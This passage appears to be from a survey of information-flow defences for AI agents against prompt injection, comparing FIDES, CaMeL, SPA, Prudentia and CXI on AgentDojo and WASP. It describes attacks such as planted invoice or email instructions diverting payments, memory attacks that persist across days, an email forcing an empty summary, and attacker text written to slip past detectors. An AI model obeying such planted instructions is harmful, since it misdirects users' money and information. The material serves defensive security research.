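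The losses have two main causes. One is that the policy is supposed to block many of the tasks that depend on what the untrusted data says, which make up more than 40% of tasks in the banking and Slack settings, compared with 5% in the office setting. The other is that GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls that lowered the context's trust. Travel tasks suffered because most of them use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context, so the variables only made them harder. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Across all tasks, its lead over the agent with only labels and checks grew to 16 points.

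Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks for designs such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, claim to do better than CaMeL on AgentDojo across several models. Their agents write programs in Haskell, a programming language in which a program's type states what effects it may have. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could break the policy. For example, a literature-search agent can't invent a reference, because its bibliography entries must have a type that only the database lookup can create. Unlike CaMeL's program, these programs can call the model again partway through to write another program, which must obey the same policy or a stricter one. That flexibility is a plausible reason for the higher score.

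These designs also take more time and computing power, because each question to the quarantined model requires another call. Costa and colleagues mention the extra delay and tokens but don't measure them.

### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons make the agent with no defence look better than it would be in practice, because companies don't let such agents act freely. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can read files on its own but asks the user before most other actions, as the Rule of Two also prescribes for agents with all three risky properties. An agent with no label checks should therefore ask a person to approve every call that changes something or sends data out, while an agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails the check.

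They counted the approvals that each design needed across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and the share of tasks that it finished with no approval at all. These are the results with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
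| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia builds on FIDES. The model sees the current label on its context and the policy on each tool, so it can avoid calls that would fail. Before it opens a hidden variable, it has to write down why it needs the contents and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving the calls that follow. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

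The reduction in approvals was larger with o4-mini, a later small model. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, planted posts diverted an undefended agent in 15% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and site. Prudentia resisted every attack without needing any approvals, completed at least as many tasks and took a similar number of steps. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote.

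Fewer prompts should improve security as well as convenience, since people who see too many start to approve them without looking. But endorsement also makes each decision matter more. An email with ten legitimate tasks can contain an eleventh from an attacker, and a user who endorses the whole email approves that one too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the right calls and stop any that came from an attack, and did not test this with real people.

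The design does not let the agent ask for the matching exception for secrecy, a general permission to release a piece of private data. Whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on who receives the data and why, so the user approves each message instead.

### Labels that last until Tuesday

Girrens and Wang designed SPA against attacks that persist in an agent's memory, such as an invoice from Monday that diverts a payment on Tuesday. For each result, SPA stores the value, its labels and a short description. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description, which is enough to identify the Acme invoice as the one to pay.

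Like CaMeL, SPA writes the whole plan before any tool runs. A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan. The stored account number still has Monday's "untrusted" label, and the payment tool requires trusted input, so the checker rejects the plan before any money moves. The model doesn't get another try after a rejection, because repeated tries might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

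SPA also labels decisions. If the plan branches on an untrusted value, even the single bit that FIDES can accept, SPA treats everything in both branches as untrusted.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 949 combinations of task and attack. With the plan fixed in advance but no label checks, 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 53.0% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Adding label checks cut successful attacks to zero and task completion to 29.0%. They then split each task into several requests, so that later requests relied on stored results. In this version, label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 0.2% includes two runs in which the checker had rejected the plan.

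The drawback of labelled memory is much better established than its benefit. In these results, the label checks nearly halved the work done and stopped four attacks, but the attack plants instructions, which fixing the plan already deals with. It rarely tries what the labels are meant to prevent, such as slipping a false account number into a payment the user wants. When Girrens and Wang let later planners read the stored values directly, successful attacks rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and they say the benchmark barely tests delayed attacks.

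The checker would reject the payment on Tuesday even if the invoice were genuine. Girrens and Wang suggest allowing some of these tasks by using labels on individual fields, or an endorsement after an explicit check.

### When everything becomes untrusted

An agent working for a whole day reads web pages, messages from strangers and private files. If each one lowers the context's trust level or shortens its list of permitted readers, the agent soon can't do anything useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Something similar happens in a network behind an inward diode, where few machines keep their original integrity level for long.

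Hidden variables slow the spread of labels. Another approach is to label each part of a tool call separately, as Santos-Grueiro does in his system, CXI. For example, when a test log names a broken file, trusted code can check that the name is a valid path inside the project, then release it only to fill in the "file" field. Agents under these rules safely completed their tasks in 231 of 400 trials on code repositories (58%), and no call bypassed the rules. CXI does not check whether a permitted change is any good.

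A third approach is to work out which inputs influenced an output, for instance by removing one and seeing whether the agent's action changes. The agent would then take on only the labels of those inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among open research questions. Until somebody answers it, it is safest to assume that everything in the context affects the output.

### Tasks that mean following a document

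Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES usually fails these tasks, "as intended" according to Costa and colleagues. A genuine bill that says "pay this amount to this account" has the same labels as a forged one, so any rule that allows the real bill also allows the forgery. Coding agents have a similar problem because they often have to follow the documentation for other people's software.

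*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web browser, which runs code from other sites but restricts what that code can do. An agent could likewise follow a document's instructions with reduced permissions. For bills, it might pay only known suppliers, up to a set amount. This is easier for a browser because it can identify exactly which site each piece of code came from. Signed documentation would help to establish the source, but it could still contain malicious instructions, just as the SolarWinds updates contained malicious code despite their genuine signature.

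Hiding the document can also lead the agent to act on too little information. In another banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but did not open the hidden descriptions. It judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed the call because no untrusted text had influenced it, even though the agent was guessing.

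### Answers that are only words

FIDES and CaMeL stop an outsider from choosing what an agent does, but the outsider can still influence what the agent writes. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The planner then follows the user's request exactly and delivers the empty summary, and no check fails.

Their default policy treats answers to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. On the sealed network described earlier, this would stop a planted paragraph from misusing the agent's tools, but the paragraph could still make the agent leave the bridge's weight limit out of its summary. A policy could require every answer to be based only on trusted data, but then the agent could never summarise an imported report.

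The software has the answer's label, so it could at least show it to the reader. SPA goes a little further. It checks each item before displaying it, replaces any that break the policy with a marker, and shows the rest. An analyst could use such a label to see which summaries rest on outside sources, but not which ones are false. On a network that imports reports all day, nearly every summary would carry the label.

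### Who decides what to trust

Every way of recovering lost tasks involves an endorsement, so somebody has to decide when one is justified. If the user decides, an attacker will try to influence what the user sees. FIDES and Prudentia use the labels to determine when a prompt must appear, and an attacker can't stop it from appearing. The contents of the prompt are harder to protect. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user where the data came from and what its labels are, but leave the prompt's design to future work.

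Software could decide instead, for example by raising a document's label once a detector finds no planted instructions in it. But detectors make mistakes, and small risks accumulate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) proposes adding up the risk over the whole task. In its example, a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message refers to a confidential matter and a 25% chance that another does. A rule that blocks anything above 50% would pass each message separately. If it is unknown how the two are related, the chance that at least one refers to the matter could be as high as 70%, so the software should block a call that uses both. The method assumes that an attacker cannot cause the detector to fail. That may be reasonable for a tool that looks for personal data in a company's own files, but it is much less reasonable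 for a detector of planted instructions, because attackers write their text to get past it.

Somebody also has to set the labels and policies before the agent starts. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although one of them may have forwarded it. A language model could draft a policy from the user's request, but then the protection would again depend on a model, and rules such as "do not share sensitive data" can't be translated exactly into software. People notice when a policy is too strict because it blocks useful work, but a policy that is too loose may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

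FIDES, CaMeL and SPA all treat the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's paragraph into the request, that paragraph is trusted too, and the user gets no prompt to confirm that they meant to endorse it.
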